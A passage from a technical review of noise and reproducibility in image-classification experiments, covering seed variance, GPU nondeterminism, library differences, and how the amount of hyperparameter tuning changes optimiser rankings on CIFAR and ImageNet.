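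If all 28 distributions were normal, a test at the 5% level would flag only one or two of them. It flagged 12, which is less than a majority but still suggests that some departures from normality are real. Most are mild, and the only two large ones belong to ResNet-56, whose scores have a long tail of poor runs. For the other CIFAR networks, the mean and standard deviation describe the results well.

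Coakley and Gundersen also quote an earlier paper by Bouthillier and others, *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019), which found that the best image classifier with one seed is often not the best with another, especially on simpler datasets. A likely reason is that good networks have similar accuracy on an easy benchmark, so even a small seed effect can reorder them. The paper also found that rankings varied widely between datasets. In the table, for example, the larger transformer is ahead on CIFAR-10 and the smaller one on CIFAR-100.

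### Why identical runs drift apart

Even when a researcher fixes every seed, repeating a training run often gives a different accuracy by default, because of the way computers add numbers.

A GPU typically stores weights and gradients as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and it rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

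One entry of a gradient can be the sum of thousands of terms. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, describe three ways in which the order or method of calculation can change between runs:

- GPU threads work in parallel, in groups of 32. When several threads add to the same place in memory, the hardware lets them in one at a time, in no guaranteed order, so the rounding errors differ from run to run.
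- Nvidia's cuDNN library has several algorithms for operations such as convolution. By default, the deep-learning library times them when it first needs the operation and uses the fastest for the rest of the run. The timings vary, so two runs may pick different algorithms, and some of these algorithms are themselves non-deterministic.
- Several processes usually prepare the training images in parallel. They can finish in a different order each time, which changes the order of the images even when the seed is fixed.

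The first two effects are very small. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that the outputs of a single cuDNN operation differed by 0.003% in one test. But each weight update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a difference can grow at every step.

Summers and Dinneen measured how a tiny change to one weight affects a training run. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under fully deterministic conditions, then repeated the run with one weight in the first layer changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies were 0.18 points apart after one epoch, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). At the end of training, after 500 epochs, the networks scored 90.0% and 90.12%.

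Across 100 runs that each began with a different one-bit change, pairs of final networks gave different labels to 10.6% of the test images on average, compared with 10.7% for pairs that started from entirely different random weights. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 percentage points with one-bit changes and 0.23 with new initial weights.

The same 14-layer network provides a direct comparison of the sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen trained it 100 times for each source, varying that source and fixing the rest:

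| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN's non-deterministic routines | 0.22 |
| All of these together | 0.26 |

If these effects were independent and added up, all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47. Instead, any one of them alone has almost as much effect as all four together, because training amplifies any disturbance. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the initial weights or the image order matters more. Jordan repeated the one-bit experiment and confirmed its main finding, but found that the result depends on training length.

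The amplification requires at least one hidden layer. A linear classifier, whose loss has a single lowest point, made exactly the same predictions after a one-bit change. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points. When Summers and Dinneen kept the runs identical for the first 50 epochs and then introduced randomness, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it was present from the start.

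The pattern also held on MNIST, on a smaller scale. A simple network with a mean accuracy of 99.14% had a standard deviation of 0.046 points across runs, or about five test images. Two runs will therefore often differ by five to ten images, and claimed improvements on MNIST can be that size.

### Sixteen runs with the seed fixed

Pham and colleagues asked how much accuracy varies when researchers fix the seeds but leave the software at its defaults. They trained six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each combination of settings 16 times, for a total of 2,304 runs and 4,838 GPU hours. Fixing the seeds gave every run the same initial weights, augmentation and dropout. All runs used the same type of machine.

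Sixteen training runs of WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with about 36 million weights, scored between 77.3% and 80.2% on CIFAR-100 despite using identical seeds, a gap of 2.9 points. When the seeds varied, the largest gap was 2.8 points, so fixing them did not reduce the variation for this network.

Pham and colleagues tried 11 combinations of library versions and two rules for choosing a checkpoint, and 2.9 points was the largest gap among them. The average gap across library versions was just over 2 points and the smallest was 1.6. They also used only 2,500 of the 10,000 official test images for the final score, and the other 7,500 for validation. If errors on different images are independent, a test set a quarter of the size doubles the standard deviation, so using all 10,000 images would reduce it from 0.7 points to about 0.35, and the largest gap to perhaps 1.5 points.

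The small test set also explains much of the variation within single classes. Among the same 16 runs, accuracy on camels varied from 38.1% (8 of the 21 camels in the test set) to 90.5% (19 of 21).

Even after this adjustment, the variation is large enough to affect published comparisons. Pham and colleagues cite a paper that claimed a gain of 0.8 points over WRN-28-10. With a standard deviation of 0.35 per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.8 points would still not be statistically significant.

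Over repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and ResNet-38 averaged 90.3%. A researcher who trained each network once could have got the worst ResNet-56 run (90.4%) and the best ResNet-38 run (91.4%), and concluded that ResNet-38 was one percentage point better. The seeds were the same in every run, so the software alone could have caused this reversal.

On MNIST, the seed affected the accuracy of LeNet networks, small convolutional designs from the 1990s, much more than the software did. When the seeds varied, LeNet-5 scored between 8.6% and 99.0%. Four of the 16 runs stayed below 20%, which Pham and colleagues attribute to unlucky initial weights. With fixed seeds, the gap between the best and worst runs was at most 1.2 points. A paper that reported only its best LeNet-5 run would not show that a quarter of the runs failed.

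Pham and colleagues also compared three core libraries, TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano, running the same code on top of each. ResNet-56's accuracy varied by 1.9 points with TensorFlow and 1.5 with CNTK, and they found no significant difference in spread between the libraries. Ordinary differences in parallel arithmetic therefore seem to act like an extra random seed, making each score less certain without favouring one library.

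### PyTorch against TensorFlow

Libraries can also differ in ways that don't average out, such as their default settings. Zvyagin, Brettin and colleagues (2021) found much larger gaps in *CrossedWires*, a dataset of paired models. They trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, using the same 400 hyperparameter settings per network in each library, for a total of 1,200 pairs. The largest gap in test accuracy was 68.1 percentage points, for VGG16.

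The gap is so large because the PyTorch model learned nothing. It scored 10.0%, which is chance level with ten classes, while the TensorFlow model scored 78.2%. In the next two largest VGG16 gaps, TensorFlow scored 10.0% and PyTorch about 75.5%, so neither library is consistently the one that fails.

The settings in these cases are far from normal practice. The 68.1-point gap occurred when the Adam optimiser had a learning rate of 0.099, about a hundred times the 0.001 in Erkek and colleagues' run, and an ε of 0.197. Adam's ε is normally about 10⁻⁸ and only prevents division by zero. Zvyagin and colleagues found these settings with a search algorithm designed to maximise the difference between the two libraries. The search allowed learning rates up to 0.1, ε up to 1.0 and batches of up to 10,000 images.

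The two libraries also use ε slightly differently. PyTorch divides the corrected gradient average by √v̂ + ε, as in the formula given earlier. TensorFlow applies the corrections in a different order, which in effect replaces ε with ε/√(1 − β₂ᵗ) at update t. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, this effective ε is about 32 times larger than the listed one at the first update, and the difference fades after a few thousand updates. The difference is negligible when ε is 10⁻⁸, but when ε is near 0.2, TensorFlow's first steps are much smaller than PyTorch's. This can't explain every failure, since TensorFlow sometimes failed where PyTorch succeeded, but it shows that two runs with the same listed settings can compute different updates.

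Each library also used its own default method of drawing initial weights, which limits the comparison. Each setting ran with only one seed, so the gaps include ordinary seed variation. The team also removed an extra pooling layer from PyTorch's VGG16 that had added about 100 million weights.

The median accuracy gaps between PyTorch and TensorFlow were 8.4 points for VGG16, 4.2 for ResNet-50 and 5.6 for DenseNet-121, and 52.3% of all pairs differed by at least five points. The search was designed to find disagreement, so these gaps are not typical. The best accuracies that the two libraries reached anywhere in the search were closer, at 78.6% with PyTorch and 79.6% with TensorFlow for VGG16, 69.9% and 67.1% for ResNet-50, and 76.4% and 77.1% for DenseNet-121. Hyperparameters tuned in one library may work badly in the other, so a researcher who re-creates a baseline in a new library with the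 original paper's settings may get a much lower score for reasons unrelated to the method.

### Whether the variation matters

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread in accuracy stayed the same after the networks had converged. Jordan argues instead that nearly all the variation comes from the limited test set and that the networks themselves are almost equally good.

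The formula for independent errors nearly matched the measured spread of the 64-epoch networks. Any variance beyond what the formula predicts must reflect real differences between the networks. Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test images, is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. For these networks, the estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 percentage points.

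Choosing a lucky seed should therefore bring almost no benefit on new images. When Jordan compared the two halves of the test set, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the mean on the other half by an average of only 0.02 points. Some seeds scored above 95% on the full test set, more than half a point above the mean, but that gain was almost entirely luck.

Jordan's finding is good news for someone who wants to use a network, since one training run is about as good as another. But results tables report accuracy on the official test images, where the seed still moves each score by about 0.15 points. With this spread, a researcher would need about 17 runs of each method to detect a real gap of 0.1 points. If anything, the finding makes single-run comparisons look worse, because it means that score differences between seeds carry almost no information about network quality.

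The argument also depends on stable training. For networks trained for only four epochs, Jordan estimates a real standard deviation of 0.52 points, which would remain however large the test set. Raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the measured standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168, but the variance in real quality grew about fivefold. Networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance of networks that reached the same 87.5% accuracy with augmentation but a fifth of the training data. The ResNet-56 runs of Coakley and Gundersen are another exception, with more than twice the spread that independent errors allow. A single copied accuracy is thus least reliable for short, unstable or poorly tuned baselines.

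### What deterministic training guarantees

Researchers can now make most training runs repeat exactly. Coakley and Gundersen list the steps this took in PyTorch 2.2 and TensorFlow 2.14. They gave the same seed to Python, to the numerical library NumPy and to the deep-learning library. In PyTorch they also switched on a mode that forces each GPU operation to use a deterministic algorithm and stops with an error if none exists. TensorFlow has a similar mode. PyTorch also needed a setting for Nvidia's matrix library, and the automatic choice of the fastest cuDNN routine had to stay off, as it is by default in that version.

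These modes are much more practical than what Pham and colleagues had. In 2020 they described a flag that made TensorFlow's cuDNN routines deterministic, but some other operations still had to run on a single processor thread. Their only complete solution was to run everything on one thread, which would take months or years for many models.

Making a training run exactly repeatable slows it down. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for cuDNN alone, but today's figure will depend on the network, the GPU and the operations it uses. Partial determinism helps little, because any remaining source of difference produces nearly the full variation. According to Coakley and Gundersen, *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang and others, 2022) reached the same conclusion and recommended controlling randomness at every level of the software and hardware or not at all.

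The guarantee holds only in a fixed environment. Coakley and Gundersen ran every experiment in the same software containers on one type of GPU, and they checked that each machine in their cluster gave the same accuracy after one epoch with the same seed. Bouthillier and colleagues had found that results changed with the GPU model and the PyTorch version, so an exact repeat in another laboratory requires the same environment as well as the same code. Few researchers who copy a baseline from an old paper can reconstruct its environment.

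Deterministic training also doesn't make a score representative, since a hundred exact repeats still give only one sample from the distribution over seeds. Using the same seed for two methods doesn't cancel the noise either, because any change to the network or the recipe disturbs the weights at least as much as a one-bit change, and after a few epochs the two runs have little in common apart from the data.

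Researchers can reduce the spread between runs with little extra training. Summers and Dinneen averaged a network's predictions over five copies saved at intervals during one run and over shifted and mirrored versions of each test image. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.26 to 0.16 percentage points. But averaging predictions also tends to raise accuracy, so the averaged score isn't comparable with that of a single network without averaging.

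## Experiments that compare optimisers under different amounts of tuning

The experiments in the previous section kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the seed, software or machine. Different papers also use different recipes, and researchers put very different amounts of effort into tuning hyperparameters. Comparisons of optimisers show most clearly how tuning affects accuracy. In one dispute, two groups trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with the same optimisers and reached different conclusions.

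A hyperparameter search has a search space, which is the range of values a researcher tries, and a tuning budget, which is the number of trial runs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) shows that both vary widely, even among the papers that introduced the standard optimisers. The Adam paper tried five learning rates, two values of β₁ and three of β₂, for at most 30 combinations. The paper on AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at every step (weight decay), listed 12 learning rates and ten weight-decay strengths, for up to 120.

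### The dispute over VGG on CIFAR-10

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) compared SGD with adaptive methods, which, like Adam, give each weight its own step size. Adam had lower validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried, including VGG on CIFAR-10. The paper also gives a simple classification problem on which adaptive methods provably reach a worse solution than plain gradient descent.

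*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) argues that both results depend on what Wilson's team held fixed. The proof leaves out Adam's ε. In the experiments, the team tuned the learning rate and its decay schedule but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults.

To test this, Choi and colleagues ran the code that Wilson's team had released. They used the same grid of starting learning rates, halved the rate every 25 epochs and kept the same penalty on large weights. They reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSprop, a related adaptive method, had higher test errors than SGD with or without momentum.

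Choi and colleagues then kept the schedule and the penalty but also tuned the momentum coefficient of SGD with momentum and the ε of the two adaptive methods. They gave each optimiser 24 random trials to find a promising range of settings and 16 more within it. All four optimisers then reached nearly the same test error. They ran each optimiser's best setting five times, so a single lucky seed does not explain the agreement.

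In a second experiment they used their own code, in which the learning rate falls linearly, and searched over its starting value, its final value and the point at which it stops falling. They kept the other optimiser settings that Wilson's team had used. Tuning this schedule alone brought all four optimisers to the same test error, within the error bars. Tuning all the settings together, including the weight penalty, improved all four and still left no difference between them.

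Either change alone closed the gap. Adam needed a different ε when the learning rate halved every 25 epochs, but not with a tuned linear schedule. The 2017 result therefore held for one combination of schedule and defaults, but not for Adam in general.

### How Adam can reproduce momentum

Choi and colleagues expected the gap to close because some optimisers include others. One optimiser includes another if, for every setting of the second, some settings of the first reproduce its updates as closely as desired. SGD with momentum includes plain SGD because the two are identical when the momentum coefficient is zero. Adam includes SGD with momentum, but only in the limit of very large ε.

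Momentum takes the step ηu, where u ← μu + g, and Adam takes the step αm̂/(√v̂ + ε), where α is Adam's own learning rate. Set β₁ = μ and let ε be much larger than √v̂:

1. Adam's running average m ← μm + (1 − μ)g is the momentum sum multiplied by a constant, so m = (1 − μ)u.
2. The denominator √v̂ + ε is almost exactly ε for every weight, so Adam's step becomes (α/ε)m̂.
3. The correction for having started at zero gives m̂ = m/(1 − μᵗ) at update t. The step is therefore α(1 − μ)u / (ε(1 − μᵗ)).
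4. With α = εη(1 − μᵗ)/(1 − μ), the step equals ηu, which is the momentum update.

Suppose √v̂ is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam divides by numbers that differ by a factor of about 100. With ε = 1, it divides by 1.01 and 1.0001, so the two weights get almost the same step size.

For every setting of momentum, Adam has a setting that behaves almost identically, so Adam at its best setting can't do worse than momentum at its best, whatever the measure of success. If a paper reports that Adam did worse than momentum, the search for settings must have missed or excluded the ones that match momentum. Choi and colleagues therefore treat Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers.

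They also found that the best values of ε on four tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, spanned ten orders of magnitude. Their best result on ImageNet, 77.1% for a ResNet-50, came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. The best published figure for momentum was 76.5%.

In the search with Wilson's code, the final range for Adam's ε ran from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, and α was at least 100,000. At such values Adam is practically equivalent to SGD with momentum. The experiment therefore shows that a tuned Adam can match momentum on VGG, but not that per-parameter step sizes help there. The linear-schedule experiment is better evidence for Adam as people normally use it, because it gave the same result without changing ε.

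The learning rate α has to grow with ε, so these settings are hard to find by accident. A researcher who raises ε to 1,000 but leaves α at 0.001 will see almost no training and may conclude that large values of ε don't work. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over ε and α/ε instead of ε and α.

Few papers give ε this much attention. Choi and colleagues list ten that used the default and eight that did not report the value. A large ε is also hard to copy from one paper to another because PyTorch and TensorFlow apply it differently.

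### Limits of the inclusion argument

An optimiser that includes another as a special case should do at least as well when both use their best possible settings, but a researcher has only the best settings that a search found. For the more general optimiser, these may be far from the best possible, because it has more hyperparameters and so a larger space to search. Choi and colleagues say that it does at least as well only with enough tuning. They used between 10 and 100 trials per optimiser, depending on the task, and noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have given similar results.

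Before those trials, however, Choi and colleagues ran a wide search and used its results to choose a final search space for each optimiser and task. For Adam with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the first space had ε between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the usual default. The final space had ε between 10⁻³ and 10, so the two ε ranges do not overlap. Someone who had stopped after the first search would probably have concluded that Adam trains this network badly. Choi and colleagues publish both spaces and acknowledge that they cannot easily quantify the effort of choosing them.

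They argue for a separate search space for each optimiser because hyperparameters with similar names can need quite different values. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates a larger momentum coefficient than ordinary momentum. Giving every optimiser the same ranges can therefore favour whichever one those ranges suit.

The inclusion argument also does not rank optimisers that cannot reproduce each other, such as RMSprop, Adam and NAdam. None of these three was a clear winner across the tasks. The argument does not predict the size of a difference either. All the optimisers reached similar accuracy at similar speed with the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, but with a language model, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target.

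More tuning reversed the ranking of Adam and momentum on CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues compared them on a small convolutional network from DeepOBS, a set of standard tasks for testing optimisers that Schneider, Balles and Hennig published in 2019. When Choi and colleagues tuned only a constant learning rate, as the DeepOBS team had done, Adam did worse than momentum. When they also tuned the schedule and the other optimiser settings, with the same network and images, Adam did better than momentum, and momentum did better than plain SGD.

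A. Feder Cooper and three co-authors later named this problem hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021). They point out that searching one range of settings can show that method A beats method B, while searching another shows the opposite. This can mislead even an honest researcher who chooses a reasonable grid and reports all the results.

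### Treating the search as part of the method

Teja S and colleagues object that the comparison by Choi and colleagues in effect assumes unlimited tuning. Someone who can run only ten trials wants to know how good a result ten trials will give. For that person, an optimiser that performs very well only within a narrow range of settings may be a worse choice than one that performs nearly as well over a wide range.

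They therefore define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution for each of its hyperparameters. They tune it by drawing random settings from those distributions. The distributions must be the same for every dataset, so nobody can adjust the search to CIFAR-10 after seeing what works there.

To compare tuning budgets, they use the expected best score that *Show Your Work* proposed in 2019, and correct an error in its published formula. The corrected formula is the weighted average that Bajgar and colleagues use for repeated seeds, except that here the m runs differ in their hyperparameters and n is the tuning budget. The jth-lowest score has weight (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ.

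As an example, suppose that five random trials of optimiser A give validation accuracies of 60, 80, 90, 94 and 95%, and five trials of optimiser B give 90, 92, 93, 93.5 and 94%. For n = 2, the weights of the five scores, from lowest to highest, are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The expected best accuracies are:

| Tuning budget (trials) | Optimiser A (%) | Optimiser B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
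| 2 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 94.3 | 93.8 |

B is better with up to three trials, and A is better with four or more. A paper that reports only the best accuracy of each would give 95% for A and 94% for B, so readers would not learn that A usually does worse with few trials. A real calculation needs many more than five trials, because the formula treats the observed scores as the full range of possible results.

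Teja S and colleagues applied this method to nine tasks, including small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task, whatever the tuning budget. Measured relative to the best optimiser on each task, the SGD variants were about 20% worse than this version of Adam at small budgets and about 10% worse at large ones. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned was 2 to 3% behind at large budgets.

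The two CIFAR tasks do not follow this overall pattern. The scores below are averages of the best accuracy over all budgets, with more weight on the small ones:

| Optimiser | What the search tuned | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Learning rate | 78.8 | 42.0 |
| Adam | Learning rate, β₁, β₂, ε | 77.3 | 38.1 |
| SGD, momentum 0.9 | Learning rate | 78.8 | 42.0 |
| SGD, momentum 0.9, weight decay 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate | 81.0 | 38.8 |
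| SGD, momentum 0.9, weight decay 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate, shape of its decay | 82.1 | 39.2 |
| SGD | Learning rate, momentum, weight decay | 79.6 | 33.2 |

On CIFAR-10, SGD with a decaying learning rate scores 3.3 points higher than the best version of Adam in the table. On CIFAR-100, the simplest versions of Adam and SGD score the same. The largest gap on CIFAR-100 is between two versions of SGD, which differ by 8.8 points because one search tuned three hyperparameters and the other tuned one.

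With budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results on the classification tasks than tuning all the hyperparameters, for both Adam and SGD. With larger budgets, tuning all of them was better on CIFAR-100, as the inclusion argument predicts. But even with the largest budget, the worst quarter of searches over all of Adam's hyperparameters did much worse than the worst quarter of searches over its learning rate alone.

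This method makes small tuning budgets look more productive than they would be on a new problem. Published optimisers do not come with probability distributions for their hyperparameters, so Teja S and colleagues had to estimate them. They ran a wide random search on every DeepOBS task, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to each hyperparameter. Eight of the nine test tasks come from DeepOBS, so the distributions already contained information about them. The reported budgets also leave out the trials used for the estimates, though all the optimisers had this help.

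### Stopping bad trials early

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, argue that random search makes optimisers that are sensitive to their settings look worse than they are. If the learning rate is far too high, a person sees the loss explode within minutes and stops the run. A random search that trains every setting to the end uses most of its compute on such runs, so it overstates the compute a person would need to tune an optimiser with many bad settings.

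They used Hyperband, a search method that trains many settings briefly and continues only with the most promising. In their CIFAR experiments a full run took at most 200 epochs, and each cut kept the best third. With these limits, Hyperband's most aggressive round starts 81 settings and trains each for about 2.5 epochs. It trains the best 27 for about 7 epochs, the best nine for 22, the best three for 67 and the last one for 200. This takes about as much training as five full runs. Further rounds start fewer settings and train them longer before the first cut, so good settings that start slowly are less likely to be dropped. By this arithmetic, a whole search covers 143 settings with about as much training as 25 full runs.

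In a small study, Xiong and colleagues asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD on CIFAR-10, from 10⁻⁸ to 10, and let them stop any run at any time. The participants' progress resembled Hyperband's more than random search's. This is weak evidence, because most of the ten learning rates were bad enough to reject early, which suits a method like Hyperband that stops runs early.

Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with seven optimisers, tuning first the learning rate alone and then every hyperparameter, including the decay of the learning rate. Their scores are also averages over the course of the search, with more weight on the early part:

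| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, learning rate only (%) | CIFAR-10, everything (%) | CIFAR-100, learning rate only (%) | CIFAR-100, everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 88.87 | 90.20 | 66.85 | 67.36 |
| Adam | 90.42 | 89.27 | 65.88 | 67.57 |

Which optimiser leads depends on how much the search tunes. On CIFAR-10, Adam leads by 1.55 points when the search tunes only the learning rate, but SGD leads by 0.93 when it tunes everything. On CIFAR-100, SGD leads by 0.97 points when only the learning rate is tuned, and Adam leads by 0.21 when everything is. The table gives no spread across repeated searches, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues conclude that all seven optimisers are competitive on the CIFAR datasets, and that adaptive methods tend to do better on more complex tasks such as language.

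Xiong and colleagues attribute SGD's better results to early stopping, but their experiment can't establish this because they also used a different network and trained for longer than Teja S and colleagues. They note that Teja S and colleagues scored below 50% on CIFAR-100, whereas their own ResNet-50 reached scores near 67%. Teja S and colleagues also used early stopping, ending a run when its validation loss had not improved for more than two epochs. Their conclusions stayed the same when they measured the budget in computing time instead of trials. Xiong and colleagues also gave every optimiser the same search ranges, which Choi and colleagues consider unfair.

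Two of the people behind DeepOBS and three co-authors of the 2019 paper by Choi and colleagues, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier disagreement over DeepOBS, later worked together on *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023). The team set up AlgoPerf, a contest that favours methods that are easier to tune. In their tests, AdamW scored higher than SGD with momentum, largely because good search spaces for momentum were hard to construct. They found that a successful method needs a search space that suits its tuning budget, and argue that an experiment can compare only specific versions of training algorithms, not whole families.

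This is close to the position of Teja S and colleagues and is compatible with the inclusion argument. Adam and momentum may have equally good best settings on CIFAR-10 and still give different results after 20 tuning trials. A published accuracy is also a result after a limited number of trials, whether or not the paper gives that number.

### Optimiser comparisons in 2026

The standard baselines have changed since this dispute. AdamW has largely replaced Adam, and the newer optimiser Muon has become a strong competitor. Muon keeps a running sum of gradients for each weight matrix and updates the weights using an approximation of the orthogonal matrix nearest to that sum, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Some comparisons still tune only the learning rate, as the DeepOBS team did in 2019.

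In April 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, a survey with tests of 23 optimisers. They took the learning rate that each optimiser's original paper recommended and tried it at 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10 times that value. The test task was ImageNet, with a small vision transformer and 100 epochs of training. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 23 optimisers, and a dash means that the run produced no result:

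| Optimiser | 0.1× (%) | 0.2× (%) | 1× (%) | 5× (%) | 10× (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 73.8 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 75.2 | – |
| AdamW | 67.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 0.3 |
| SGD | 48.1 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| AdaBelief | 29.2 | 40.2 | 58.6 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| LARS | 8.3 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 53.7 | 58.3 |
| RMSprop | 54.3 | 43.4 | 20.5 | 6.1 | – |

The best results for AdaBelief, LARS and RMSprop were at the edge of the survey's grid, where accuracy was still rising. RMSprop gained 10.8 points when its learning rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 times the recommended value, so an even lower rate would probably have done better. The survey's ranking therefore understates these three optimisers by an unknown amount. Choi and colleagues had guarded against this by checking that the best values in their final search spaces were away from the boundaries.

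Each row of the grid is centred on a published recommendation, so an optimiser looks robust if its authors recommended a good value for this kind of network. This makes the grid an imperfect measure of how easy an optimiser is to tune. Muon still has the strongest case in the table for being easy to tune, since its accuracy stays above 75% from 0.2 to 5 times the recommended rate.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 with the learning rates that had worked best on the transformer, without a new search. SGD scored 75.9% and Adam 74.5%, whereas Adam had led on the transformer by 72.2% to 64.4%. The survey's recipe for the ResNet uses binary cross-entropy as the loss, but some optimisers, including SGD, trained unstably or failed with it, so Zhang and colleagues gave them the more usual cross-entropy loss. The ResNet scores for SGD and Adam therefore reflect different losses as well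 as different optimisers.

Searches are this limited mainly because of the compute time they need. The 115 runs of the learning-rate sweep on the transformer took about 544 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or nearly five hours each. A grid of five values for each of two hyperparameters would have taken about 2,700 hours. Fifty trials per optimiser, the number Choi and colleagues used on ImageNet, would have taken about 5,400 hours.

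CIFAR is much cheaper, but CIFAR searches can be just as narrow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced *Zeta*, an optimiser that first rescales each weight's gradient as Adam does and then applies Muon's matrix step. They trained two vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each optimiser. With the larger transformer, AdamW's accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate:

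| Learning rate | AdamW accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57.05 |
| 0.0002 | 57.98 |
| 0.0003 | 52.10 |
| 0.0004 | 42.58 |

Doubling AdamW's learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0004 lowered its accuracy by 15.4 points. Muon's best accuracy on the same network was 64.53%, 6.6 points above AdamW's best. If AdamW had been run only at 0.0004, Muon's lead would have been 22 points. Muon was much less sensitive to the learning rate, and its accuracy stayed between 62.95% and 64.53% at rates from 0.0008 to 0.002.

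AdamW treats each weight separately and Muon treats a matrix as a whole, so neither can reproduce the other. The inclusion argument therefore cannot rank them, and only experiments can. Muon beat AdamW on both transformers in the Zeta paper and on ImageNet in the survey, so it is probably better for vision transformers when tuning is light. The size of its advantage on CIFAR-100 is less certain, because Chen and colleagues fixed the weight decay at 0.05 for every optimiser and did not report searching over ε or the shape of the schedule. Changing those two settings closed the gap between Adam and SGD on VGG.

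The paper's own method improves on Muon by much less, 0.30 points on the smaller transformer and 0.81 on the larger one. Chen and colleagues express these gains as relative improvements of 0.46% and 1.26%, which look bigger. In Coakley and Gundersen's experiments, the accuracy of vision transformers on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.36 to 0.45 points between seeds, so two single runs of one method would often differ by 0.30 points or more. The larger gain could also be due to chance.

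The number of learning rates tried also differed between optimisers. On the smaller transformer, Chen and colleagues report three learning rates for AdamW, five each for Muon and Zeta, and nine for AdaMuon, another variant of Muon. AdaMuon's accuracy rose from 59.83% at the lowest rate to 63.96% at the eighth of the nine. If its search had covered only the five rates used for Zeta, its best score would have been 63.04%, almost a percentage point lower. The main table gives the highest accuracy from each sweep, so the same images were used to choose the learning rate and to measure the final score, which tends to favour the optimisers with longer sweeps.

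## Experiments that change training length, network or data processing

Besides optimiser settings, papers differ in training length, in which network a given name refers to, and in how images are processed before training and at the final test. Researchers have measured the effects of many of these choices by changing one and holding the rest fixed. Some of the effects are much larger than the gains claimed for new methods.

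### Training length

Longer training usually helps on CIFAR-10, and the gains continue well past 100 epochs. Coakley and Gundersen trained two of their networks with 11 different epoch budgets, using 100 seeds for each. The table gives five of the 11:

| Epochs | ResNet-20 mean (%) | ResNet-20 range (points) | ViT-S/8 mean (%) | ViT-S/8 range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.94 | 11.04 | 56.23 | 3.29 |
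| 50 | 88.20 | 2.18 | 75.32 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 90.18 | 1.54 | 77.45 | 1.49 |
| 125 | 90.58 | 1.81 | 77.76 | 1.72 |
| 200 | 91.19 | 1.18 | 78.16 | 1.31 |

Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy by 1.01 points for ResNet-20 and 0.71 for the vision transformer. A baseline copied from a 100-epoch paper can therefore be about a point too low for a fair comparison with a method trained for 200. After 10 epochs, the best and worst ResNet-20 seeds were 11 points apart.

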